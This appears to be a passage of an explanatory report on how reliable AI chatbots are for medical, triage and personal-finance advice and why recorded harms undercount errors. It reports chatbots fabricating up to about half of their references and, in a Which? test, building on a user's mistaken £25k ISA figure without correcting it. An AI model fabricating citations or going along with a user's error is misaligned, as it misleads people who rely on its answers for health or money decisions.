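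Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave models information about each patient in stages, as a doctor would receive it. Early on, the models had to make a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. After receiving test results, they named the final diagnosis, which every model got right more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham.

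A model failed a list if it left out one correct condition or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of 15 options correctly 90% of the time would therefore fail about 79% of the lists, assuming its mistakes were independent. Overall accuracy, which seems to include credit for partly correct answers, was between 81% and 90%.

The researchers conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers when a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The failure rates alone don't establish this, because they include lists that were too long as well as lists that were too short. The researchers also turned off web search and optional reasoning settings, so current chatbots may do better in normal use.

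Still, the gap between early and final diagnoses matters to patients, who usually ask a chatbot about symptoms before having any tests. Accuracy on a complete case file is weak evidence of how well a chatbot can answer at that point.

Smaller tests of newer chatbots have found fewer serious errors. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put 11 common searches about a wrist injury to four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight of the 44 answers were inaccurate or misleading, but the researchers judged none of them potentially harmful. They used ordinary searches about a single injury, so the difference from Tiller's 50% may reflect the choice of questions as much as progress in AI.

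Some chatbots still fabricate many of their references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which left readers with less to check but also spared them fabricated references in those answers.

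### Advice about when to go to hospital

Wrong advice about how urgently someone needs care can do harm within hours. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians judged how urgent each was. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race, insurance and access to transport, which gave 960 conversations, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

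AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. Making its advice more cautious overall would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but missed less obvious ones. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool advised a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours.

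In an asthma case, the AI's explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but its advice was to wait. A doctor would have noticed the contradiction, but a patient who didn't know how dangerous those signs were would have had little reason to question the advice. The medical detail might have made it more convincing.

The test's design may explain part of the high error rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the researchers made the system choose one of four lettered options and barred it from asking questions. In a real conversation, the system could say "see a doctor tomorrow, but call an ambulance if your breathing gets worse", which no single letter can express. But Bean and colleagues found that real users leave out symptoms, whereas clinicians wrote the scenarios in this test. Results in ordinary use could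 therefore be better or worse than in the test.

### Documented harm to patients

Audits identify answers that could hurt someone, but they don't track whether anyone was hurt. Draelos and colleagues, for example, rated between 5% and 13% of four older chatbots' answers to patients' questions as unsafe.

Evidence of actual injuries comes mostly from individual reports. In a 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, doctors described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

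The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have applied a correct answer to the wrong situation. Without the conversation, nobody can tell how much ChatGPT contributed to his mistake, how sure its answer sounded or whether it included advice to check.

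### Tax and savings

In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools. One question contained a deliberate error, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. Which? reports that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much.

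Here the error began with the user, and the chatbots made it more believable by building on it. Searching the government's website would have settled the question, but someone who already believes the figure has no reason to look it up.

This error would probably cost little. If the extra £5,000 earned 4% interest outside the tax-free allowance, a higher-rate taxpayer who had used up their other allowances would owe £80 a year in tax. They would also have to sort out the overpayment with HMRC, the tax authority.

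Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* describes a later test in which five chatbots answered 15 common personal finance questions and Which?'s own experts rated the answers. Which? found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, an error that could cost users more than the previous one.

For a basic-rate taxpayer who sells shares, the rate rose that month from 10% to 18%. Suppose she has a taxable gain of £10,000.

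| | Rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 10% | £1,000 |
| Correct answer | 18% | £1,800 |
| Shortfall | | £800 |

HMRC could also charge interest and, if it decided she had been careless, a penalty of up to 30% of the shortfall (£240). The outdated rate was once correct, so an old official page would support it, and she would have to check the source's date as well as its content.

The tests don't show how many people follow such advice. In a Which? survey, about half of British AI users said they trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, and about one in six always or often relied on AI for financial advice, according to UKTN (2025). Which? found that almost half of AI users used ChatGPT, the most popular tool, which had the second-lowest score in the first Which? test.

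### What the records leave out

The number of recorded cases, $R$, depends on more than how often AI makes mistakes:

$$R = N \times e \times c \times w$$

$N$ is the number of filings prepared with AI, $e$ is the share with a serious AI error, $c$ is the share of those errors that someone catches, and $w$ is the share of caught errors that a court discusses in a decision that reaches the database. Only $R$ is known.

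The 361 American entries for lawyers in 2026 are therefore consistent with very different error rates. If lawyers prepared a million filings with AI and half of the bad ones reached the database, the error rate would be about 0.07%. If they prepared 100,000 and only one bad filing in 20 reached it, the rate would be about 7%.

For the same reason, a fall in recorded cases could mean that AI tools make fewer errors, that people catch fewer of them, or both. Better models may invent fewer court cases while still misdescribing real ones, and courts seem to record misdescriptions less often.

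Audits avoid the missing denominator because the researchers know how many questions they asked. But the researchers also choose the questions, and a test full of planted mistakes or misinformation can't show how often the AI makes errors in everyday use. Audits also measure answers rather than what people do with them.

Court records leave out advice that helped, since a judge has no reason to write about a correct citation. Someone who won a claim with a chatbot's help, or who went to hospital in time because of one, would not appear in any of these collections. Judging whether people are better off with AI advice also requires knowing what they would have done without it. Some would have asked a professional, and others would have searched the web or done nothing.

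Many harmful errors go unrecorded. In court, an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, but nobody has the same reason to check whether a patient could have gone to hospital a day earlier or whether someone paid more tax than they owed.
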